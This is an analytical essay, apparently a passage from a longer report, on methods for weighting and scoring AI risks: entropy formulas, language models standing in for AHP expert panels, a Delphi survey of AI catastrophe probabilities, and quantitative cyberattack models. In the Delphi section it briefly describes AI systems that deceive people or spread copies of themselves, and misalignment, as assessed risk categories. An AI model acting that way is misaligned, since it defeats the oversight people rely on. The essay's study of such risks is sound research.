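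Their model has six dimensions, which cover how sensitive the data are and how the values are distributed. Instead of asking experts to score the datasets on each dimension, the authors use formulas based on logarithms and on Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's measure:

S = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q)/(q − 1)

Here pᵢ is the share of records with a given value, and q controls how much rare values count. For q = 2, S is the probability that two records drawn at random, with replacement, have different values. If a column has four equally common values, S is 0.75. If one value makes up 97% of the records and three others make up 1% each, S is about 0.06. This model uses entropy as an indicator's value, whereas entropy weighting uses it to set the indicator's weight.

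The model then assigns each dataset to a risk level by fixed thresholds instead of ranking it against others, which avoids rank reversal. In a test on a real fitness dataset, the model reportedly identified features with abnormal distributions and a high risk of revealing people's identities.

This division of labour is sensible because a computer can count repeated values better than an expert can estimate them. Only the scoring of the options has changed, though, so experts presumably still weight the six dimensions, and somebody still has to set the thresholds and q.

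Other hybrids combine two sets of weights for the same indicators, often by multiplying the AHP weight by the entropy weight and rescaling the products to sum to one. Roszkowska favours combining entropy with expert judgement over using entropy alone. But multiplication can cancel the expert's view. If an expert gives the first danger in the three-model example a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the entropy weights are 0 and 1, the first danger ends up with a combined weight of 0. Averaging the two sets instead gives the first danger 0.45 and the second 0.55, although the expert considered the first nine times as important.

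### Learning weights from recorded harm

An optimiser could learn more meaningful risk weights if it had data on harm. For each system, the data would need to include readings on the same indicators, taken before any harm occurred, and a record of what happened afterwards. The optimiser could then search for the weights whose composite scores best predicted the harm, and the assessors could test those weights on systems left out of the search.

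The number of systems would have to be much larger than the number of indicators. AGISE has 17 indicators, so even if harm were an exact weighted sum of the readings, determining the weights would take at least 17 sufficiently different systems, and many more if the data were noisy. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) addresses a similar problem, in which a model fits the reference options well but others badly, by penalising complicated models and selecting only some of the criteria.

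The records would also have to show how much people used each system. If one chatbot causes 30 known incidents in 100 million conversations and another causes 10 in 10 million, the first has more incidents in total, but the second has more than three times as many per conversation. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they seldom record how much a system was used or its earlier test results. They also rely heavily on news coverage and miss harms that nobody reported.

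Even complete records could produce the wrong weights. If a developer restricts a chatbot to vetted customers because it did badly on jailbreak tests, the chatbot may cause little harm, and the optimiser would then give jailbreaks too little weight. Correcting for this would require data on which safeguards were in place. People would still have to judge how serious a leaked medical file is compared with a financial loss. A danger that has not yet caused any recorded harm would get little or no weight, however severe it might be. The method is therefore most promising for frequent harms that an organisation already measures in one unit, such as a bank's losses from transactions that its fraud detector wrongly approved.

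## Language models in place of the expert panel

Good records of harm are rare, so most schemes still get their weights from experts. Experts are expensive and answer long questionnaires slowly, while a language model can fill in a comparison matrix in seconds, so several researchers have tried using models as the panel or as assistants to a human panel.

### Thirty-eight people and four AI platforms

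*Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025), by a researcher in water management at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, reports a survey from late 2024 in which people and chatbots answered the same questionnaire. Each respondent compared six challenges that AI poses to society in pairs, making 15 judgements on Saaty's scale. The people were professors, researchers and doctoral students from 15 countries, mostly academic colleagues of the author. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI, which was still in development.

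The author calculated eigenvector weights for each participant and combined them within each group by geometric mean. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an AI vendor's summary of the study, lists the results for both groups, and they match the figures discussed in the paper:

| Challenge, in the order of the questionnaire | People | Rank | Platforms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 0.259 | 1 | 0.445 | 1 |
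| Economic disruption | 0.166 | 4 | 0.225 | 2 |
| Ethical and moral considerations | 0.226 | 2 | 0.110 | 3 |
| Resource and infrastructure limitations | 0.085 | 6 | 0.101 | 4 |
| Social and cultural resistance | 0.093 | 5 | 0.069 | 5 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.171 | 3 | 0.050 | 6 |

Both groups ranked privacy first, but they disagreed about regulation. The people gave privacy 1.5 times the weight of regulation, and the platforms gave it 8.9 times the weight. According to the abstract, both groups considered social and cultural resistance the least important challenge, but it ranked fifth of six in both. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.49. A random order of the six challenges would match the people's order at least that well about 18% of the time.

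The platforms were more consistent, with a mean consistency ratio of 0.061 against 0.093 for the people. Three of the platforms scored between 0.035 and 0.044, but Gemini scored 0.123, which is above Saaty's limit. Among the people, 24 of the 38 were below the limit, and two had ratios of about 0.26. The author had excluded six others for being far too inconsistent, so 20 of the 44 people who completed the questionnaire exceeded the limit. The most consistent person entered 1 in every cell and explained that any challenge left unmanaged could become the critical one.

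The paper also reports the average distance between each participant's weights and those of their group, which was 0.040 for the people and 0.037 for the platforms. The author takes this as confirming each group's "competency and quality", but members of a group can agree with one another and all be wrong. The four platforms also seem to have disagreed with each other about as much as the people did.

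The sample and the questions both limit what the comparison can show. The author sent 52 questionnaires to people on his own extended email list, and eight either did not reply or considered themselves unqualified. Those who answered worked in fields from engineering to economics, and nothing suggests that they specialised in AI risk. Many already used chatbots every day. To choose the six challenges for the questionnaire, the author drew on ChatGPT's answers after asking it to list ten and then rank them by importance. The categories also overlap, because the questionnaire's description of ethical considerations includes privacy, which is listed as a separate challenge.

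### The order of the list

The platforms ranked the six challenges in the same order the questionnaire listed them, which the paper does not mention. If the list was in random order and had no influence on the ranking, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 720.

The layout of the matrix may explain this. Participants fill in the cells above the diagonal, where a number above 1 favours the item listed earlier. A model that tends to enter whole numbers there will therefore rank the items in the order of the list, whatever they are.

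Suppose a program that knows nothing about AI enters 2 for neighbours on the list, 3 for items two places apart, and so on up to 6. Its weights come close to those of the platforms:

| Position on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mechanical rule | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The program's consistency ratio would be about 0.02, better than that of any platform in the study.

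This does not prove that the platforms followed such a rule. The paper describes the list as in no particular order, but ChatGPT's ranked answers went into it and may have influenced the sequence. Asking the platforms again with the list shuffled would help to settle this. The author concludes from the low weight for regulation that AI systems may prioritise issues differently from people, and that governance frameworks must take this into account. Without the shuffled test, the low weight may reflect only regulation's last place on the list.

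Order effects are a known concern when language models compare things in pairs. Li (2025) estimated the error rates of six models (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Qwen) in comparing texts, without needing to know the correct answers. One version of the method asks about each pair twice, with each text placed first once. If a model errs with probability p in either order, and the two errors are independent, its answers will contradict each other with probability

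2p(1 − p)

A model that contradicts itself on 18% of pairs would have an error rate of 10%. A second version repeats the comparisons to estimate a separate error rate for each order. Li concludes that pairwise comparison by language models scales poorly.

AHP software normally hides errors caused by the order in which two indicators are presented, because it fills in the lower half of the matrix with reciprocals. An assessor using a language model could instead ask it for both halves in separate conversations. If the model rates privacy 5 times as important as regulation when privacy comes first, but regulation twice as important as privacy when regulation comes first, neither number should go into a risk score. This check would not detect a bias that doesn't depend on the order.

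### Seven personas of one model

In *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI*, Svoboda and Lande (2024) used GPT-4 for almost every step of an AHP exercise. Their goal was to protect a company's data centre against social engineering, in which attackers trick staff into giving them access or information.

The researchers first set up a customised version of ChatGPT called "AHP Guide" and gave it one of Saaty's papers to draw on. It recommended using five to seven experts, and the researchers asked it to invent seven. One was "Dr. Ava Chen", a cybersecurity strategist with a doctorate and more than 15 years of experience. They then made a customised chatbot for each persona, with instructions about its expertise and manner.

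Each persona proposed seven criteria. After removing duplicates, Svoboda and Lande had 45 left. The personas rated each from 1 to 9, and the seven with the highest totals became the top level of the hierarchy. Similar rounds produced three sub-criteria for each criterion and five possible defences.

The personas then filled in the comparison matrices. Each persona needed one matrix for the criteria, seven for the sub-criteria and 21 for the defences, which makes 203 in all, although the paper counts 231. The researchers combined the personas' answers by geometric mean and calculated the final scores:

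| Defence | Score |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive employee training | 0.2774 |
| Advanced intrusion detection | 0.2240 |
| Cloud data backup | 0.1938 |
| Updated training for security staff | 0.1795 |
| Stronger physical barriers | 0.1254 |

The combined matrix for the seven criteria had a consistency ratio of 0.016, and most of the personas' own matrices were below 0.01. The researchers report that GPT-3.5 had failed to build consistent matrices. GPT-4 also occasionally failed to follow the rules of AHP, but a reminder was enough to correct it.

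The paper prints Dr. Ava Chen's matrix for three sub-criteria as an example. Its entries are 2, 3 and 2, exactly what the mechanical rule would produce for a list of three. The final weights also follow the list order in five of the seven groups of sub-criteria, whereas about one would do so by chance. The order may reflect the earlier votes, which would make the match less suspicious. The top-level criteria don't follow this pattern, as the one listed last received the largest weight.

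That criterion was service level agreements, contracts in which a supplier promises things such as responding within a certain time. It received a weight of 0.264, while awareness of social engineering received 0.120. Among the 21 sub-criteria, the suppliers' response time ranked first and the effectiveness of training programmes eighth. These priorities are surprising for a defence against attackers who deceive employees.

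Svoboda and Lande consider the final ranking reasonable because it matches the consensus among human experts that employee training is the best defence. This match is reassuring about the ranking of the defences, but it doesn't test the weights. GPT-4 may also have learned the consensus from its training data, in which case a single question could have produced the same top choice as the 203 matrices.

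Svoboda's *Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025) gives a second account, describing runs through OpenAI's API, dated 10.2.2025, with a fixed seed and settings that reduce random variation. But its combined matrix matches the one from 2024, and its final scores agree with the earlier ones to four decimal places. A new run through a different interface would be very unlikely to reproduce all of these figures, so the two publications count as reporting one result, and the
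 second is not treated as a replication.

Svoboda tested the ranking by removing each persona in turn and recalculating. He reports that employee training stayed first and that its lead over the runner-up "remained unchanged", but gives no figures. The lead probably changed a little, because it could only have stayed exactly the same if the seven personas had given almost identical answers. He also recommends repeating the whole procedure at least three times and reporting how much the results vary, but he does not report this variation himself.

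Its low cost is the strongest argument for the method. The 2024 paper estimates that the whole analysis costs about $4, compared with $700 for seven human experts who each work two hours at $50 an hour. The $4 estimate does not include the researchers' time, but even a much higher one would leave plenty of money for repetitions.

### How many judges are seven personas?

A panel is useful partly because its members make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when their answers are averaged. Let each judge's error have the variance σ², and let the errors of any two judges have the correlation ρ. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

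σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

This makes n judges worth n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. For seven judges, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand personas would be worth no more than two independent judges.

The GPT-4 personas' judgments are likely to be highly correlated, because the same trained model invented the personas and answered for all of them, and they compared the same items. If training led GPT-4 to overrate the importance of service contracts, a different name and biography are unlikely to correct that.

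The personas produced some variety, since the researchers removed only four of their 49 proposed criteria as duplicates. Persona instructions evidently change what the model writes. Human experts are not fully independent either, because they read the same reports and may all overrate a danger that has recently been in the news.

A small experiment could measure how much the personas contribute. The researchers could prompt the model as Dr. Ava Chen seven times and compare the spread of her weights with the spread among the seven personas. If the two are about equal, the personas add only random variation. Averaging would reduce that variation but leave any error that all seven share. Using models from different developers would probably be better than using seven personas of one model, but those models may share some errors too, because developers train them on much of the same text.

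### Agreement with itself, with other models and with people

To replace a panel with a language model, assessors need three kinds of evidence. The model's answers should agree with one another. They should stay similar when someone rewords the prompt, shuffles the list or switches to another model. And they should agree with the judgements of qualified people or, better, with what later happens. The studies above cover these tests unevenly:

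| Study | Within one model | Across prompts and models | With people or outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* | Consistency ratio for each platform | Four platforms, same questionnaire | 38 academics; no outcomes |
| Svoboda and Lande | Consistency ratios | Seven personas of GPT-4 | General consensus on training; no panel |
| Svoboda | Same ratios | Removal of one persona at a time | No panel |
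| Li | Repeated comparisons of texts | Both orders, six models, five types of text | Method needs no correct answers |

The consistency ratio is the easiest of these tests to pass, and it shows even less about a language model than about a person. A low ratio suggests that an expert understood the question, but a model can produce a consistent matrix just by following a numerical pattern, and its training data may have included many worked examples of AHP.

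Testing a model by its agreement with people requires the right people and a standard for how much agreement is enough. When the platforms and the academics disagreed about regulation, the study could not show which group was closer to the truth. One useful standard would be the difference between two panels of security specialists who fill in the same hierarchy independently. If a model's weights are no further from either panel's than the panels' are from each other, the model may be an acceptable substitute. Svoboda acknowledges the need for a human panel to fill in the same hierarchy as the models, but leaves it to future work.

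The models in these studies are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the comparison with 38 people used chatbots from 2024. Newer models are likely to follow the rules of AHP more reliably, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. Assessors would have to test each new model again to see whether it is also less sensitive to the order of a list and whether its errors are more independent.

### Helping people correct their own answers

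A language model can also assist a panel without replacing it, as Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak (2025) propose in *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models*. They believe that people often contradict themselves because they have not fully understood the task, and that automatically adjusting the numbers cannot fix this.

The proposal is based on a literature review. The researchers searched for work from 2023 to 2025 on AHP and consistency, screened the 178 results, followed up references, and analysed 24 articles. Most of these concentrated on algorithms that lower the consistency ratio, and few measured whether users understood the result or were satisfied with it. In one exception, Sato and Tan found in simulations that the consistency ratio did not correlate significantly with how well the weights fitted people's perceptions.

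In the proposed procedure, the expert fills in the matrix as usual and software checks it for contradictions. If it finds one, such as the circular judgements in the first worked example, the language model explains it in ordinary words and prompts the expert to review the answers involved. The expert decides which answer to change, if any.

Unlike AGISE's automatic repair, this leaves the final decision to the expert. It could also help many people, since almost half of the academics compared with chatbots exceeded the limit. A conversation might have saved some of the six questionnaires the author discarded.

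But the model could also influence the expert. Asking "Did you mean that jailbreaks matter more than errors?" suggests an answer, and a tired expert may accept it. The final weights would then be partly the model's, even though a person approved them. It is safer to list the three conflicting answers and ask which she would like to reconsider.

A good trial would need a baseline without a language model, such as Ishizaka and Siraj's interactive correction process. Researchers could randomly assign experts to a conversation with the model, a plain list of the conflicting answers, or a second look at the form without help. They would then need to measure more than consistency ratios. Maceika and colleagues suggest the experts' confidence, satisfaction, mental effort and understanding of the task.

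### Building the hierarchy

Doc2AHP, a method from 2026, uses language models to choose the criteria from documents and arrange them in a hierarchy, which must happen before the criteria can be compared. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a leader guides several AI agents towards a consensus, and the result has explicit criteria and weights that a user can trace. The summary reports that Doc2AHP performs significantly better on complex tasks than approaches that give less evidence for their conclusions and vary from run to run. It also reports that Doc2AHP works with models from the small Llama-8B to GPT-5.2, while the alternatives get much worse with weaker models.

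The measure of performance is NDCG@5, which compares the top five places of a ranking with a reference ranking. In a common version, each option has a relevance value rᵢ, and the ranking earns

r₁/log₂ 2 + r₂/log₂ 3 + r₃/log₂ 4 + r₄/log₂ 5 + r₅/log₂ 6

where r₁ is the relevance of the option in first place, r₂ that of the second, and so on. Dividing this by the total for the ideal order gives a score of at most 1. Suppose that five options have relevance values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Swapping the best two lowers the score to 0.96, while swapping the worst two lowers it only to 0.996. This suits a buyer who cares mostly about the top of the list.

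If there are only these five options, though, a ranking in exactly the reverse order still scores 0.72. A result of 0.85 would be less impressive than it looks, and the comparison with a baseline matters more than the score. A high score is also evidence of agreement with qualified people only if they produced the reference ranking, since a reference produced by another language model would show only that the two models agree.

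DualJudge, another method from 2026, applies fuzzy AHP to the outputs of language models. People can check its results more directly than they can check risk weights, because they can read the same outputs and say which they prefer.

Language models have also been tested on choosing the objectives of a decision, a task close to choosing the criteria for a hierarchy. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) reports on a peer-reviewed comparison of ChatGPT with experts. Generative AI could suggest viable objectives for organisations and policymakers, but the overall quality of its objectives fell short unless people intervened.

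For a risk score, a missing criterion is worse than a slightly wrong weight, because it adds nothing to the score and no consistency ratio can reveal the omission. Reviewing a list of criteria takes an expert much less time than filling in matrices. In the data-centre exercise, GPT-4 proposed the 45 criteria and its ratings eliminated 38 of them. A security specialist could have read the list in a few minutes and objected to the omissions before the personas made any comparisons.

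## Asking experts for probabilities instead of weights

Assessors can ask experts how likely a risk is to cause a stated amount of harm by a stated date, instead of how important the risk is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries for such probabilities for 24 risks. The risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists.

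They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the other members' anonymised answers and reasons, and anyone can revise an answer. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and the written reasons can clear up misunderstandings. Saaty wanted AHP experts to debate until they agreed, but a Delphi panel can finish without agreeing.

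### Three rounds and five levels of harm

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the questionnaire asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. The experts divided 100 points among five levels, which the researchers defined for ten areas of harm. Three of those areas were:

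| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
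| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

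### Eighteen risks above 10%

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24. The five averages were 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralisation.

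Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, which counts negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. These are the top five:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
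| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

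A 21.5% chance of catastrophe includes the chance of a $100 billion loss as well as the chance of a million deaths. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole were better off.

The 10% line is also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers call it a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. With mitigations, AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) is below the line at 9%, while environmental harm is above it based on the judgement of at most 34 people.

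### How far the experts disagreed

The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the panel's average, but individual answers varied much more. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Since no answer can be below 0%, many experts probably gave answers close to zero and a few gave very high ones. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%. Another, rating discrimination, gave 70 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe harm and none to catastrophe.

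Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. The researchers set a formal test of consensus only for the questions of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it.

They do not report how much the panel's answers changed between rounds, but some experts described changes in their comments. One raised their severity rating for competitive dynamics after reading others' arguments that racing leads to cutting corners on safety. Another raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. Others defended their minority views. The questionnaire filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

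The panel may be more worried than experts in general, because some members nominated themselves and each rated risks from their own field. The researchers also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%.

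### Why the probabilities cannot simply be added

Adding 18 probabilities of 10% gives 180%, which cannot be the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. It does have a meaning, because on average 1.8 of the 18 risks would cause a catastrophe. But the chance of at least one depends on how the risks are related. If they were independent, it would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

If all 18 catastrophes could only happen together, the probability of at least one would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this probability. They warn readers not to infer that the panel considers at least one catastrophe highly likely, because the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

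### Checking a forecast against events

A forecast of a defined event can later be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by 2030, the panel's forecast of 21.5% scores 0.05 and a sceptic's forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. If they do cause one, the panel scores 0.62 and the sceptic 0.98.

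This rule also rewards honesty. If an expert believes the chance is q but answers p, the score she should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. AHP has no comparable reward. An expert who gives jailbreaks a weight of 0.65 has stated how much they matter relative to other indicators, and usually no event by 2030 or any other date could prove her wrong. Weights learned from recorded harm are an exception.

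A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 21.5% was right, and scoring all 24 risks adds less evidence than it seems to. If the catastrophes are strongly correlated, the most likely result could be five years without any of them, even if every probability was right.

The study's definitions would also make its probabilities hard to score. Several experts took the threshold of $100 billion over five years to mean $20 billion a year, and one of them wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Scorers would have to decide how much of a scam's cost to attribute to AI, and how to classify a loss of $50 billion, which falls into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". If governments adopt some new measures, the business-as-usual scenario will not have happened, and the other scenario is too vague for anyone to say whether it did. In principle, probabilities are easier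 to test than AHP weights, but this study would need much stricter definitions before anyone could score it fairly.

### Equal scores, different dangers

Suppose a company faces two risks. Each year, there is a 90% chance that fraudsters trick its chatbot into paying $1 million in refunds, and a 0.09% chance that an attacker uses the chatbot to reach the company's payment system and steals $1 billion. The expected loss is $900,000 a year in both cases, so an expert might reasonably call them equally important. AHP would then give each a weight of 0.5.

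The company needs to treat the two risks very differently, because it can budget for the refunds but the theft could bankrupt it. Over ten years it will probably pay for about nine refund frauds, and there is a 1% chance that it will suffer the theft. The equal weights don't show these differences, but a probability and a loss for each risk would.

The Delphi study's mean severity has a similar weakness. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both score 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%. An expert who is certain of substantial harm gives a risk a mean severity of 3, and so does an expert who divides her points equally between negligible and catastrophic harm. Yet the first expects losses of at most $100 million, while the second expects losses of at least $50 billion.

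Mean severity uses the numbers 1 to 5 as weights, so the step from negligible to minor harm counts as much as the step from severe to catastrophic. This choice also affects the ranking. Misalignment has about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information, yet only false information is in the top five by mean severity. The researchers also published the probabilities, so readers can use a different scale.

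### Where AHP has the advantage

AHP can take much less work than asking for probabilities. The 24 risks fall into seven domains, so an expert could weight them all with 60 comparisons, 39 within the domains and 21 between them. Rating the severity of all 24 in both scenarios takes 240 numbers. AHP also breaks a large question into small ones, and assessors often use it with a handful of experts. A small panel can use the Delphi method too, but experts disagree so widely about catastrophe that the panel's average would depend heavily on who took part.

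More importantly, AHP can express values. Experts may agree on the probability of a financial crash and of an authoritarian takeover but disagree about which is worse. The Delphi study had to settle that question in advance when it defined its harm levels. Its catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. Its substantial level starts at one death or $1 million. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

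Each expert on the same panel also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, which is closer to a judgement of importance. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth but ranked 20th by severity. The difference may reflect values that the severity scale missed, but it may also arise because experts could choose from all 24 risks, including those outside their expertise.

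A scheme could use forecasts to estimate how likely each kind of harm is and AHP to judge how bad each kind is relative to the others. Readers who disagreed with the result could then tell whether they disputed a prediction or a value judgment.

### Other techniques for AI developers

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power that AI developers could use to assess catastrophic risks. AHP is not among them. The paper strongly recommends three: the Delphi method, lists that sort risks into types, and risk matrices, which place each risk in a grid by its likelihood and its consequences. A risk matrix would put the refund fraud and the payment theft, which AHP weighted equally, in opposite corners.

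Two of the other techniques would fill gaps in the Delphi study. In cross-impact analysis, experts also estimate how events affect one another's likelihood. Those estimates are needed to combine the 18 probabilities. In bow tie analysis, assessors draw a risk's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and mark the safeguards that could interrupt each path. The Delphi study did not cover which safeguards would work. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques together and to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

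Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build an estimate from the steps that lead to harm. They developed the method for cyberattacks, where the expected annual damage is:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. Each attack has three steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so it succeeds 2% of the time. If each successful attack costs $500,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year. Suppose a new AI model then makes one step easier. Raising the last chance from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the expected damage to $30 million, while raising the first from 0.5 to 0.7 increases it only to $14 million.

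In this approach, an indicator such as a score on a hacking test matters to the extent that it changes one of these numbers. Experts estimate that change in a modified Delphi process, giving a most likely value and a range. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage. A regulator can compare the result with a fixed limit, as in aviation, where US rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If the model predicts ten times the usual damage but yearly losses barely change, the assessors know they need to correct the model.

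The precision can still mislead, because errors multiply. If each of the four factors could be off threefold, the product could be off 81-fold in the worst case, or about ninefold if the errors are independent. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that little data links real harm to AI, which makes such models hard to validate. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The Delphi panel put inequality and unemployment above 10% even with mitigations, so assessors still have to rely on broader expert judgement for one of the panel's most persistent risks.
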